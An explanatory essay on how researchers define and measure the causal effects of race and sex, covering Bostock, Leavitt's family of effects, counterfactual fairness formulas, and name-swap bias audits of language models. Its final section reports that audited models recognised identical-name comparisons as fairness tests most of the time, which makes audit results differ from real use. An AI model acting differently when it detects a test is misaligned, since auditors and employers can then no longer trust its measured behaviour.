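Researchers could test whether a racial category is causally consistent by checking whether the people in it respond alike. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, describe the two-model approach as "empirically untested" and take a step towards testing it. Instead of starting from familiar categories, they use an algorithm that sorts detailed profiles into groups by their effects. Two profiles x₁ and x₂ belong together if

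P(Y | do(x₁)) = P(Y | do(x₂)).

This rule would recover exactly the two racial categories at employer A, but would leave every profile in its own group at employer B. The researchers relax the rule by using k-means, a standard method that sorts cases into a chosen number of groups with similar values. With two groups and equally weighted profiles, k-means puts employer B's Black applicant from the rich neighbourhood (6%) with the two white applicants (10% and 8%), and leaves the Black applicant from the poor neighbourhood (2%) alone. Race is therefore not the best two-group summary of this employer's behaviour, even though it matters in every comparison.

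Huang and colleagues applied their method to three sets of real data. In an American job-training experiment, it separated younger from older participants. A regression then showed that training raised the incomes of those older than average by about $2,500 and had no detectable effect on the younger ones. The second dataset came from an experiment that gave people free newspaper subscriptions. The third covered changes in redlining, the grading of neighbourhoods as risky for mortgages, and showed no clear effect on poverty or house prices.

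These results show that an algorithm can find groups with different responses, but they don't test whether "Black" and "white" are such groups. The redlining study used the racial make-up of an area as one of its background variables. Huang and colleagues also prove that some approximately consistent grouping always exists, where consistency is measured by average effects across large parts of each group, but these groups need not resemble races.

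### What the choice of alignment can and can't settle

The two-model reply succeeds against the claim that race can't be a cause because nobody can set it independently of its parts. A thick constructionist can say that race caused a callback, as long as she specifies an alignment and, if that alignment is not consistent, a rule for averaging.

Modelling sex or race as a summary of finer-grained traits doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to dividing effects into direct and indirect ones. Mossé and colleagues keep all the constituents of gender out of the model that contains gender, although its other causes and effects may appear there. If choice of department is part of sex, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think, the coarse model contains sex and admission but not department, and the detailed model contains department but not sex. The natural direct effect requires Y(s′, D(s)), which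 can be defined only in a model that contains both sex and department. A researcher could still calculate a total effect of sex on admission, but Pearl's test for discrimination uses the direct effect.

Much of the remaining dispute is then about the alignment, meaning which profiles count as which race. Suppose people in another society count anyone from a rich neighbourhood as white, much as Brazilian employers are more likely to record graduates as white. With the same callback rates as at employer B, there are now three white profiles, at 10%, 8% and 6%, and one Black profile, at 2%. The effect of race ranges from 4 to 8 percentage points instead of from 2 to 8, and the unweighted average is 6 points instead of 5. Modularity holds within the models on either alignment, so we can't use it to choose between them.

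An alignment records who counts as a member of which race, so it doesn't capture some of the dispute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow that ancestry and appearance may decide membership, even though social relations make race the kind of thing it is. They could therefore accept the same alignment as a thin constructionist and still disagree just as much about what race is.

On Leavitt's account, a thick constructionist doesn't need a second model. They can hold that descent, actual or presumed, determines who belongs to a race, and that the category also includes the traits that tend to go with membership. Any race can then occur with any combination of those traits. For example, a white person arrested in Brownsville is an unusual case, but still white. This is simpler than using an alignment, and it keeps the direct effect of membership well defined. But it depends on descent determining who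 belongs. If a degree or an address can change a person's race, race and those traits can't occur in every combination, and a modeller would again need separate models for them.

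## Deciding which traits should change with the category

Anyone who imagines changing a person's sex or race also has to decide which other traits should change with it. In 2020 the US Supreme Court faced this choice in the cases of three employees who had lost their jobs for being gay or transgender.

### Two comparisons for one dismissal

Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock soon after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company fired Donald Zarda days after he mentioned that he was gay. A funeral home fired Aimee Stephens, whom it had hired as a man, when she wrote that she would start living and working as a woman. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of sex but doesn't mention sexual orientation or transgender status.

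The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the employees in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the law requires a but-for test, which changes "one thing at a time" to see if the outcome changes. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. The employer would not have objected to a woman married to a man, so the man's sex is one cause of his dismissal, and the law requires only one.

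The employers replied that this comparison changes two things, because a woman married to a man is also heterosexual. To isolate the effect of sex, they wanted to compare the fired man with a woman married to a woman. They would have fired her too, so in their view sex made no difference.

The majority answered that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer who fires both a gay man and a lesbian has broken the law twice. They also thought the employers' method would excuse obvious discrimination, such as hiring only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. A woman rejected as a mechanic would compare herself with a man who applied for the same job. The employer could object that this comparison also changes whether the applicant conforms to 1950s gender roles, and that the right comparison is a man who applied to be a secretary. He would have rejected that man too, but nobody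 thinks this makes his policy lawful.

Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that Justice Clarence Thomas joined, wrote that the majority "loads the dice" by describing its two employees as both attracted to men. An employer who objects to homosexuality sees a second difference between them. Alito added two more employees to the comparison:

| Employee | Attracted to | Same sex? | Employer's decision |
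| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man | Men | Yes | Fires |
| Woman | Men | No | Keeps |
| Woman | Women | Yes | Fires |
| Man | Women | No | Keeps |

The two who lose their jobs have different sexes and are attracted to different sexes. They share only their orientation, which Alito took to be the employer's real motive. He added that an employer could ask applicants to tick a box if they are gay, and so apply this policy without knowing anyone's sex. The majority replied that an employer who rejected everyone who ticked a box marked "black or Catholic" would still be discriminating, even without knowing which applicants were black and which were Catholic. They also pointed out that no one could explain who should tick the box for gay applicants without mentioning sex.

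Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented separately. The majority linked both dissents to the employers' argument that a man in Bostock's position would ordinarily say he lost his job for being gay, not for being a man. It answered that people in conversation name only the most informative cause.

### Two traits that determine a third

Let S be the employee's sex, P the sex of the people the employee is attracted to, and O the employee's orientation, which is "gay" if S and P are the same and "straight" if they differ. Any two of these determine the third, like a total test score and its two halves. Nobody can change S while holding both P and O fixed, so the three are not independently settable. The majority held P fixed and let O change, while the employers held O fixed and let P change. We can't use the instruction to change one thing at a time to decide which of them was right. We can't use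 the algebra either, because we can calculate P from S and O as easily as O from S and P.

Both sides agreed about what the employer would do in every case. If we hold P fixed and change an employee's sex from male to female, someone attracted to men keeps their job instead of losing it, and someone attracted to women loses their job instead of keeping it. If there are equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero. If we hold O fixed, the effect is zero for every individual. The majority's result therefore depends on both holding P fixed and looking at individuals.

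Holding P fixed also gives an odd result for bisexual employees. An employer who fires a man for being bisexual would also fire a woman attracted to both sexes, so the but-for test finds no sex discrimination, though the employer's prejudice may be much the same as in Bostock's case. Kipps (2025) points out in *Bisexuals, Bathrooms, and Beyond* that the Court did not address whether its ruling protects bisexual and nonbinary people.

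Discrimination against interracial couples has the same structure. It involves the employee's race, the partner's race, and whether the two match. *Title VII's Statutory History and the Sex Discrimination Argument* used this analogy to support gay employees before the ruling. If a state punishes a Black woman for marrying a white man, changing the husband's race changes how the state treats her. Likewise, changing the sex of a lesbian's partner changes how her employer treats her.

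Alito accepted that discrimination against interracial couples is race discrimination, but he thought this was hard to explain from the words of the statute alone, because the employer applies one rule to employees of every race. His explanation was historical. Bans on "race-mixing" helped keep Black people in an inferior position, and he saw no comparable project to subjugate men or women behind discrimination against gay people. The table of four employees would look the same in both cases whether or not he was right about the history, so he needed something other than the counterfactual to distinguish them.

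### Whether a value-free fact can settle the choice

While the cases were pending, Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman argued in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes* (2020) that no value-free fact settles which comparison is right. Two of the three had signed a brief for the employees, and they thought the but-for test sometimes gives the correct verdict. Their title refers to songs in which each singer imagines being a man. On their reading, the better treatment each singer imagines would come from what people expect of someone with a male body, and neither singer thinks the body alone would bring it.

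They argue that we can't change a person's physical sex without also changing which of these expectations apply. If we change an employee in a dress from a man to a woman and keep the dress, it goes from breaking a convention to following one. We can compare a man and a woman who dress alike, or a man and a woman who dress equally conventionally, but not both at once. We face the same choice with Kohler-Hausmann's two job candidates in identical skirts.

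Stephens's case depended on this choice. If we hold clothing fixed, we compare her with an employee whom everyone has regarded as female since birth and who wears a skirt to work. The funeral home wanted to hold nonconformity fixed and compare her with someone born female who identified as a man. The employers' lawyers reasoned in the same way about showers, saying that the right comparison for a man who uses the women's shower is a woman who uses the men's.

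Dembroff and colleagues think people choose whichever comparison makes what they already consider wrong count as discrimination. They say conservatives dislike comparisons that change only a person's sex, because separate bathrooms would then count as discrimination, but are happy to change only race, because affirmative action then counts as discrimination.

Dembroff and colleagues would replace the but-for test with three questions. What do people expect of men and women? Do those expectations explain the employer's decision? And is acting on them the kind of wrong that Title VII prohibits? In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm refused to promote a woman whom some partners found too aggressive. They explain the refusal by the norm that women should not be aggressive. To call the refusal discrimination, one must add that the law ought to disrupt that norm.

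Counterfactuals can still help answer the first question. If people react differently to a dress when we change the wearer's sex, we learn that they judge dresses by who wears them. But such a test can miss a case that Dembroff and colleagues regard as sex discrimination, in which an employer fires both men and women for being emotive, sensitive and caring because he looks down on qualities he considers effeminate. The test misses this because he would still fire the employee if we changed their sex.

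Dembroff and colleagues call the thought experiments "inherently indeterminate", which seems too strong. Each comparison in *Bostock* has a definite answer, which nobody disputed. The disagreement was about which comparison the law requires. A legislature could settle that by naming the traits to hold fixed, though Dembroff and colleagues find no such guidance in Title VII. Their second question also looks causal, like the earlier question of how police would treat white drivers without the norm of leniency. Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing a contrast requires value judgements, and offer their alignments as a way to state these judgements precisely enough for others to challenge.

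### Effects that let other traits differ

The employers in *Bostock* said that a fair comparison must hold everything but sex constant, and many researchers say the same about race. Leavitt rejects this requirement for race and says that people on both sides of the debate have accepted it. Wasow and Sen accept it when they study one element of race at a time, and Kohler-Hausmann accepts it when she concludes that racial discrimination can't be an effect of race.

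Leavitt gives an example from France, where researchers sent employers applications from people of Senegalese origin and varied only the applicant's religion. Fewer employers would have responded positively to the Muslim applicant. This is evidence about religious affiliation, but French public debate mostly contrasts Muslims of North African origin with Christians of European origin, and the experiment included neither group.

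Let y(b, v) be the average decision that a set of decision-makers would make about a Black person with other traits v, and y(w, v′) their average decision about a white person with other traits v′. An effect of race is any difference of the form

y(b, v) − y(w, v′).

The traits v and v′ may be the same or different, so this defines a family of effects. The effects range from the all-else-equal effect, which always sets v = v′, to the within-race effect, which lets all the traits differ.

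Mixed effects lie between these two. To define one, a researcher divides the other traits into f, which must match, and g, which may differ by race. With ρ(f) for weights that are the same for both races, and q_b(g | f) and q_w(g | f) for how common g is among Black and white people with traits f, the mixed effect is

the sum over f of ρ(f) × [the sum over g of y(b, f, g) × q_b(g | f), minus the sum over g of y(w, f, g) × q_w(g | f)].

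For instance, a researcher studying police violence might let a civilian's dress and neighbourhood differ but hold fixed whether the civilian was openly carrying a weapon, since only the weapon can justify force.

### Charging in two districts

Suppose a team of prosecutors handles arrests from two districts. They charge 50% of the people arrested in the first and 30% of those arrested in the second, regardless of race. The first district accounts for 80% of the Black arrestees and 20% of the white arrestees.

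The all-else-equal effect is zero, because the prosecutors charge Black and white arrestees from the same district at the same rate. For the within-race effect, we average the charging rates using each group's own mix of districts. This gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46% for Black arrestees and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30% = 34% for white arrestees, so the effect is 12 percentage points.

Now suppose that these are the rates for people with no criminal record, and that a record adds 20 points in either district. Of the Black arrestees, 60% have a record, compared with 40% of the white arrestees, and within each race a record is equally common in both districts. There are now four possible effects:

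| Traits held fixed | Traits that differ by race | Effect of being Black on charging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| District and record | None | 0 |
| District | Record | +4 points |
| Record | District | +12 points |
| None | District and record | +16 points |

All four rows describe the same prosecutors making the same decisions. Someone who thinks a record is a good reason to charge a person, but an address is not, would choose the third row. Computer scientists make a similar choice in path-specific fairness, when they decide which paths from race to an outcome are acceptable.

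In the first version of the example, the 12-point within-race effect seems to be an effect of place rather than race. The prosecutors pay no attention to race, so they would make the same decisions if we changed every arrestee's race and kept the district the same. Changing only the district would move the charging rate by 20 points.

Leavitt replies that the within-race effect is a causal contrast, not merely a gap between two groups, because it compares how the same prosecutor would respond to two files. Suppose instead that each district had its own office, and that the first would bring charges in 50% of any files it received and the second in 30%, regardless of where the arrests took place. The overall rates would still be 46% and 34%, but the gap would come entirely from which office read the files. No prosecutor would respond differently to a Black arrestee's file than to a white arrestee's,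 even if the addresses differed too, so the within-race effect would be zero.

Leavitt also argues that what race is determines whether we should remove the link between race and place. For a thin constructionist, a Black and a white arrestee from the same district differ in everything that race consists of. A thick constructionist thinks the higher chance of living in a heavily policed neighbourhood is part of the racial category. On this view, holding the district fixed leaves only nominal membership, which Leavitt compares to the string without the bundle of sticks.

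The first reply is convincing, but the second will persuade only people who already hold a thick view. Suppose 80% of the arrestees who support one football club come from the first district, compared with 20% of those who support its rival. The same calculation gives a 12-point effect of supporting the first club, even though the prosecutors don't know which club anyone supports. Nobody would accuse them of discriminating against its supporters. The arithmetic doesn't show why race is different from club support, so anyone who reports the 12 points as an effect of race needs a further argument that place is part of race. Even without that argument, the number is useful because it measures how much the prosecutors' attention to place disadvantages Black arrestees as a group.

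### What an experiment has to randomise

A single experiment can measure every effect in the family. Leavitt sets out three conditions for this when the researcher controls the file:

- A prosecutor's decision on one file must not depend on which files the others receive, or on the other files that prosecutor reads.
- Chance must determine who reads which file, with the same probabilities for every prosecutor.
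- Every kind of file that counts towards the chosen effect must occur in the experiment.

Race and the other traits in the files don't have to be independent. A researcher could send out 400 files of Black arrestees from the first district and 100 from the second, with the numbers reversed for white arrestees. For each race, the charging rates would still be about 50% in the first district and 30% in the second. The researcher could then weight the districts equally to get the all-else-equal effect of zero, or use each group's own weights to get the within-race effect of 12 points.

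Many researchers would say that race and district are confounded in this experiment. Leavitt would use that word only for a different problem, in which the files that prosecutors receive depend on what the prosecutors are like. If the strictest prosecutors received most of the Black arrestees' files, their strictness would look like an effect of race. Randomising who reads each file prevents this, whereas making race independent of district in the files only selects the all-else-equal effect, and does so only if the researcher takes the weights from the design.

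Researchers seldom treat this as a choice. Leavitt cites a review of conjoint experiments, in which people judge profiles whose traits vary at random. In 88% of the articles reviewed, researchers made all values of each trait equally likely, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their probabilities in the main text.

The method works here because any race can occur with any district, as in the Brownsville example. In *Bostock*, by contrast, no man can be both attracted to men and straight, so no experiment could hold all three traits fixed or supply the missing case.

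### Setting a file and changing a perception

In the charging example, each file states the arrestee's race and district, so the researcher decides what the prosecutor sees. If the file contains only a name, the researcher decides much less. The name DeShawn may lead a prosecutor to think the arrestee is Black, and perhaps also that he is poor and has a criminal record. The prosecutor's associations then determine which other traits change with perceived race.

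Leavitt defines the effect in this case only for decisions where the name changes perceived race from white to Black. It is the average difference between how the prosecutor responds to everything they perceive under one name and how they respond to everything they perceive under the other. This is an all-else-equal effect if only perceived race changes, and a mixed or within-race effect if beliefs about poverty change too. The researcher can't choose between these effects by reweighting the data, as they could with a full file.

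To estimate this effect, the researcher divides the name's effect on decisions by its effect on perceived race, as Rose proposed. Many researchers assume that this works only if the name changes nothing but perceived race. Leavitt shows that a weaker set of conditions is enough. As well as randomising the names, the researcher has to assume that:

- the name affects decisions only through what people perceive about the person;
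- nobody reads the names in reverse, taking DeShawn to be white and Connor to be Black;
- if the name doesn't change a reader's perception of race, it doesn't change the reader's other perceptions either.

For example, suppose the name DeShawn changes perceived race for 80% of readers and makes them 5 percentage points more likely to charge the arrestee. If the name has no effect on the other 20%, the average effect is 4 points, and dividing by 0.8 correctly gives 5. But suppose the name makes the other 20% think the arrestee is poorer, without changing what race they think he is, and this makes them 10 points more likely to charge him. The average effect is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, and dividing by 0.8 gives 7.5 instead of 5.

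Among the readers whose perception of race does change, beliefs about poverty can change too. This affects what is being estimated but doesn't make the estimate wrong.

### Hispanic candidates and campaign Spanish

Leavitt applied both approaches to an experiment that Zárate and colleagues published in 2024. Hispanic adults in the United States read about a state representative seeking re-election, either Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. They then heard a campaign speech that was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, which the same voice actor spoke with an American or a native accent. The participants rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined trust, liking, feeling represented and willingness to vote for him.

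Zárate and colleagues compared the two candidates within each version of the speech. They found that participants preferred the Hispanic candidate in the English version but detected no preference in either Spanish version.

Leavitt reanalysed the two Spanish versions, using weights from real campaigns for the US House of Representatives between 2010 and 2018. Among candidates who advertised in Spanish, 4% of the Anglos and 83% of the Hispanics used a native accent. These were the average ratings in the experiment:

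| Candidate | American accent | Native accent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 |

For the within-race effect, each candidate's ratings are weighted by the actual share of that group's candidates who speak with each accent. The weighted averages are 0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62 = 0.60 for the Hispanic candidate and 0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63 = 0.50 for the Anglo candidate, so the effect is 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.15. For the all-else-equal effect, both candidates get the same weights, 48% for the American accent and 52% for the native one, and the effect is −0.01, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.03.

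Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters do reward Hispanic candidates, but for being Hispanic in the way such candidates usually are. One could also say that voters reward a native accent, since it raised the Anglo candidate's rating by 0.14 and the Hispanic candidate's by 0.13. The same question came up with race and place. An Anglo politician deciding whether to work on her accent needs to know the effect of the accent itself, but the within-race effect is more useful to a party that wants to predict how voters will respond to its usual candidates.

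The all-else-equal result of no preference also applies only to speeches that contain Spanish. When both candidates spoke in English, participants preferred the Hispanic candidate. If Leavitt had included the English speeches and given them substantial weight, the all-else-equal effect would probably have been positive too, and the contrast between the two effects would have been less stark.

Zárate and colleagues had also asked participants what race they thought the candidate was, so Leavitt could estimate the effect of perceived race. In English, the name and label raised the share who saw the candidate as Hispanic by 86 percentage points, and seeing him as Hispanic raised his rating by 0.14 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.20). In both Spanish versions, the estimated effect of perceived race was indistinguishable from zero.

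The accent also affected which race people perceived. In English, 8% of participants thought the Anglo candidate was Hispanic, but with a native Spanish accent, 35% did. People in a separate survey rated the name Josué as much more foreign than white names and somewhat more working-class. The English result may therefore include a response to perceived foreignness, and Leavitt does not claim it is an all-else-equal effect.

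### What the category is and which treatment is wrong

A theory of what a category is doesn't determine which traits to hold fixed. In *Bostock*, Alito took sex to mean biological sex, and the majority assumed the same for the sake of argument, but they chose different comparisons. In the charging example, a thick constructionist has a reason to let the district differ by race, but might hold it fixed to find out whether the prosecutors respond to anything besides the district.

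Moral and legal standards can also override the theory. Leavitt cites the US Institute of Medicine's 2002 definition of racial disparities in health care, which excludes differences due to patients' clinical needs and preferences. Researchers who apply this definition hold health fixed and let income differ by race. They don't have to decide whether poor health is part of race, because a doctor should give a sicker patient more treatment either way. Similarly, a thin constructionist can object to the 12-point effect as unjust.

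If the aim is to detect discrimination, which traits should change with the category seems to depend mostly on which treatment is wrong. The nature of the category matters more when the aim is to describe how people respond to typical members of a group, as in the study of Hispanic candidates.

Leavitt wants to separate the moral question from the causal one. Values may determine which effect a researcher should measure, but they have no role in estimating its size once the researcher has specified it. Two people who disagree about whether prosecutors may consider place can still agree that the effects are 0 and 12 points. Another experiment could resolve a disagreement about those numbers, but not one about whether place is a fair reason to charge someone.

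Kohler-Hausmann objects to this separation because she thinks the word "discrimination" both describes and judges. On her view, we can't measure discrimination neutrally and then ask whether it is wrong. Before measuring it, we have to decide which people are alike in the ways that matter, and that requires a view of what they are owed. The mechanics example supports her. We reject the comparison with a male secretary because we think a woman should be free to apply for a mechanic's job, not because we have learned anything new about the employer.

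This is a good argument against treating any single effect as the neutral measure of discrimination, but it doesn't show that the size of each effect is a moral matter. It is easier to see what people disagree about if we separate the question of which effect to count as discrimination from the question of how large each effect is.

*Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* (Hellman, 2020) proposes a rule for US constitutional law that uses both kinds of question. When a government uses sex to predict another trait, courts would ask why sex predicts it. If the likely reason is past injustice, the use of sex is presumptively wrong because it compounds that injustice. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), the armed forces had used sex to predict whether a service member had a dependent spouse. The prediction was accurate, but probably because women had been kept out of employment. Hellman thinks different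 fitness standards for men and women may be acceptable, since injustice probably doesn't explain why men can do more chin-ups on average.

A court could apply this rule without deciding whether economic dependence is part of what it is to be a woman. The court would still have to make a moral judgement, because "injustice" is a moral term. But historians can establish which laws and employers kept married women out of paid work, and people can agree on that history even if they disagree about whether it was unjust.

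## Fairness tests for algorithms

A bank that uses a program to decide on loans also has to choose which traits should change with an applicant's sex and state that choice in a formula the program can satisfy. In 2017 and 2018, computer scientists proposed several such formulas based on structural causal models. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann wrote their 2020 paper in response to this kind of work.

### Counterfactual fairness

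Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, such as sex or race, X the person's other recorded traits, U the unmodelled factors, and Ŷ(a′) the prediction the person would receive under do(A = a′). The program is counterfactually fair if, for everyone with X = x and A = a,

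P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute could take. There are three steps to the calculation:

1. Infer the person's unmodelled factors from the record.
2. Replace the equation for A with the new value a′.
3. Recompute the other variables from their own equations and the inferred factors.

Suppose a lender calculates a score by subtracting the loan an applicant wants from the applicant's yearly income, both in thousands of dollars, and approves scores of 15 or more. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men:

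- income = 50 − 10A + U₁
- loan = 30 − 5A + U₂
- score = income − loan

A woman who earns 42 and asks for 29 scores 13, so the lender turns her down. In step 1, we infer that U₁ = 42 − 40 = 2 and U₂ = 29 − 25 = 4. In step 2, we set A to 0. In step 3, her income becomes 50 + 2 = 52 and her loan 30 + 4 = 34, so she scores 18 and the lender approves her. The program is not counterfactually fair to her, even though sex is not one of its inputs.

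Step 3 relies on mechanism invariance, because it uses the old equations for income and loan size after step 2 replaces the equation for sex. The assumption is easier to defend for one applicant than for a whole society, since one more man in the workforce won't change what men earn.

Step 1 also assumes that U₁ = 2 describes something she would have kept as a man. If she earns more than most women because she is a midwife, it is hard to say what the extra 2 would correspond to in a man's life.

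Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not influence. Here those variables are U₁ and U₂, and using them amounts to adding 5 points to every woman's score. But the program then has to take sex into account, which the US legal doctrine of disparate treatment forbids, according to *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim 2022).

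Ignoring a sensitive attribute such as race can itself cause unfairness. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. People of a certain race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race unless it takes race into account.

Even a perfect prediction of who will default on a loan can fail a fairness test that forbids race from affecting the prediction. If a prejudiced employer rejects a qualified applicant because of her race, and she defaults because she has no job, her race is a cause of the default and therefore affects the prediction.

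*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) accepts Kohler-Hausmann's point that protected attributes are social constructs and uses it to argue for this kind of calculation. If a protected attribute is a social construct that influences a person's other traits, those traits should change when the attribute does. Counterfactual fairness allows for these changes, unlike a comparison that holds everything else equal.

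This is a good reason to prefer the total effect to an all-else-equal comparison. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann might say that lower pay is part of being a woman in our society rather than an effect of it. On either view, her income should change along with her sex. The disagreement matters more when a researcher lets some traits change and holds others fixed.

### Fair and unfair paths

Counterfactual fairness treats the whole effect of an attribute as unfair. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, think this is often too strict. They regard the effect of sex on admission to Berkeley through choice of department as fair. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, say that which paths are unfair depends on the setting. A physical fitness test may be appropriate for a construction job but not for an accounting job, so the path from gender through the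 test to hiring could be fair for the construction job and unfair for the accounting job.

Chiappa and Gillam define a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Suppose the lender thinks the pay gap is unjust but sees nothing wrong with men and women asking for loans of different sizes. Then the path from sex through income is unfair, and the path through loan size is fair.

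*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes a two-pass calculation. The first pass uses the applicant's actual sex and gives an income of 42 and a loan of 29. The second sets her sex to male, and each equation then uses the new values for inputs along the chosen paths and the old values for all other inputs. The score is therefore the new income minus the old loan, 52 − 29 = 23.

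| What changes | Income | Loan | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 42 | 29 | 13 |
| Sex, along both paths | 52 | 34 | 18 |
| Sex, along the income path only | 52 | 29 | 23 |
| Sex, along the loan path only | 42 | 34 | 8 |

She loses 10 points through the unfair path and gains 5 through the fair one. Chiappa and Gillam would correct her income to 52, leave her loan at 29 and approve her. If people also asked to borrow 20 cents more for each extra dollar they earned, the correction would also add 2 to her loan, and she would lose 8 points through the unfair path.

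Nabi and Shpitser look for the probability model closest to the original in which the unfair effect stays within chosen limits. Chiappa and Gillam object that this method has to average over traits such as income, so it does not use an individual applicant's actual income.

Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim divided the gap between groups into three parts in 2018, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still uses their division. Besides the direct and indirect effects, there is a spurious effect,

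P(y(a₀) | a₁) − P(y(a₀) | a₀),

where y(a₀) is the outcome under do(A = a₀). It is the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone had the attribute a₀. For example, if the women who apply happen to be older than the men and the lender favours older people, age will affect the gap even though sex makes nobody older.

Plečko and Bareinboim turned this into a general template, the standard fairness model, which contains the attribute, the outcome, the variables between them and any confounders. A court could use it to work out how much of a gap remains after setting aside the paths that an employer can justify as a business necessity. They say that the mechanisms in such a model are "assumed to be invariant unless explicitly intervened on", which is the modularity assumption.

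### Why separate paths need more than a total effect

The total effect compares the applicant with a man who has the income and loan she would have had as a man. The score of 23 is for someone who counts as a man in the equation for income and as a woman in the equation for loan size. To interpret that score causally, we have to assume that sex could take different values in the two equations at once.

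Nabi and Shpitser say such a combination is intuitive when a treatment has two separate parts, such as the smoke and nicotine in smoking. Sex might divide in a similar way. Perhaps pay depends on how employers perceive an applicant, while borrowing depends on how her parents taught her to handle money. The employers' perception and the parents' teaching could each change without the other, and a modeller could give each its own variable.

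On a thick view, though, lower pay and cautious borrowing may both be part of a single social status. We can then compare a woman with a man, but it is unclear what it would mean for her to have a man's status in only one respect. The same problem arose with the direct effect of the total score on a two-part test.

The corrected file describes a possible applicant, since plenty of people earn 52 and borrow 29. A bank can adopt the correction as a policy and defend it by arguing that women's pay is unjustly low. But it may not be true that she would have scored 23 if sex had not affected her pay.

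### Editing what the program reads

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, already thought that interventions on gender or race were "notoriously difficult to conceptualize". They proposed intervening on proxies instead, such as a person's name or the language spoken at home. A program with output R does not discriminate through a proxy P if, for all values p and p′,

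P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

Deleting a proxy for race, such as a name, from the program's input does not always remove the proxy's effect on the output. Suppose employers pay people with distinctively Black names $4,000 a year less because of their names. A lender that scores applicants only on income, at one point per $1,000, will then score these applicants 4 points lower because of their names. To cancel this penalty, the lender has to read the name and add the 4 points back.

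In that example, the name affects years of a person's working life before the application. Editing the name on a finished application changes only the program's input. Both parts of modularity then hold by design, because an engineer can enter any combination of values into the fields, and the program's code and parameters stay the same between runs. The difference between the outputs is the effect of the edit, apart from any randomness in the program.

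In the loan example, changing the sex field from female to male doesn't change the score, because the lender's formula doesn't use that field. Changing the applicant's sex in the causal model adds 5 points. A bank that reports only the first result could truthfully say that its program doesn't use sex, while still passing on the effects of unequal pay.

### Name swaps in language models

Researchers now run audit studies on large language models by editing names in this way. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) wrote four pairs of applications for each of about 6,000 real US job advertisements, 24,024 pairs in all. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone interview.

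The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, returned "yes" for only the white name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of all pairs. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by between 0.6 and 3.0 percentage points, and the gaps for the other six could be due to chance after allowing for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models after the initial stage explain the reversal, but their experiment doesn't test this.

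A later audit, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found no clear difference in either direction. It sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. It used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and gave every profile 40 names. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was no more than about half a percentage point.

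Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in the rankings to check that they could have found a real one. They recovered a large bias almost exactly but could not reliably detect the smallest ones. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, an effect comparable to or larger than that of any demographic group.

Vohra and Ravikiran also gave models several applications that were identical except for the names. The models always ranked these equal, and 89% of the time their output described the request as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applications also differed in quality. An employer reading an ordinary résumé has no such hint that it is part of an experiment. So the effect of an edit can be measured exactly in an audit and still be different when a company uses the same model in actual hiring.

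Names also convey more than race to language models, as they do to human employers. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the choice of racial cue matters. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary or legal advice, and indicated the user's race by a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. They measured how each cue changed the answers compared with no cue.

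The changes for Black and white users were almost the same given the same type of cue, with an average correlation of 0.98. For users of the same race, the correlation between different types of cue was only 0.66. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others for white users.

"The effect of race on this model" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the effect of raising total cholesterol. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another name-swap study, treats its racial labels as shorthand for what names signal, not as facts about applicants. That seems the right way to read all these audits. They can show that a model responds to a name under particular instructions, but not how race affected the education and work history in a real applicant's file, because the researchers use the same file with each name.

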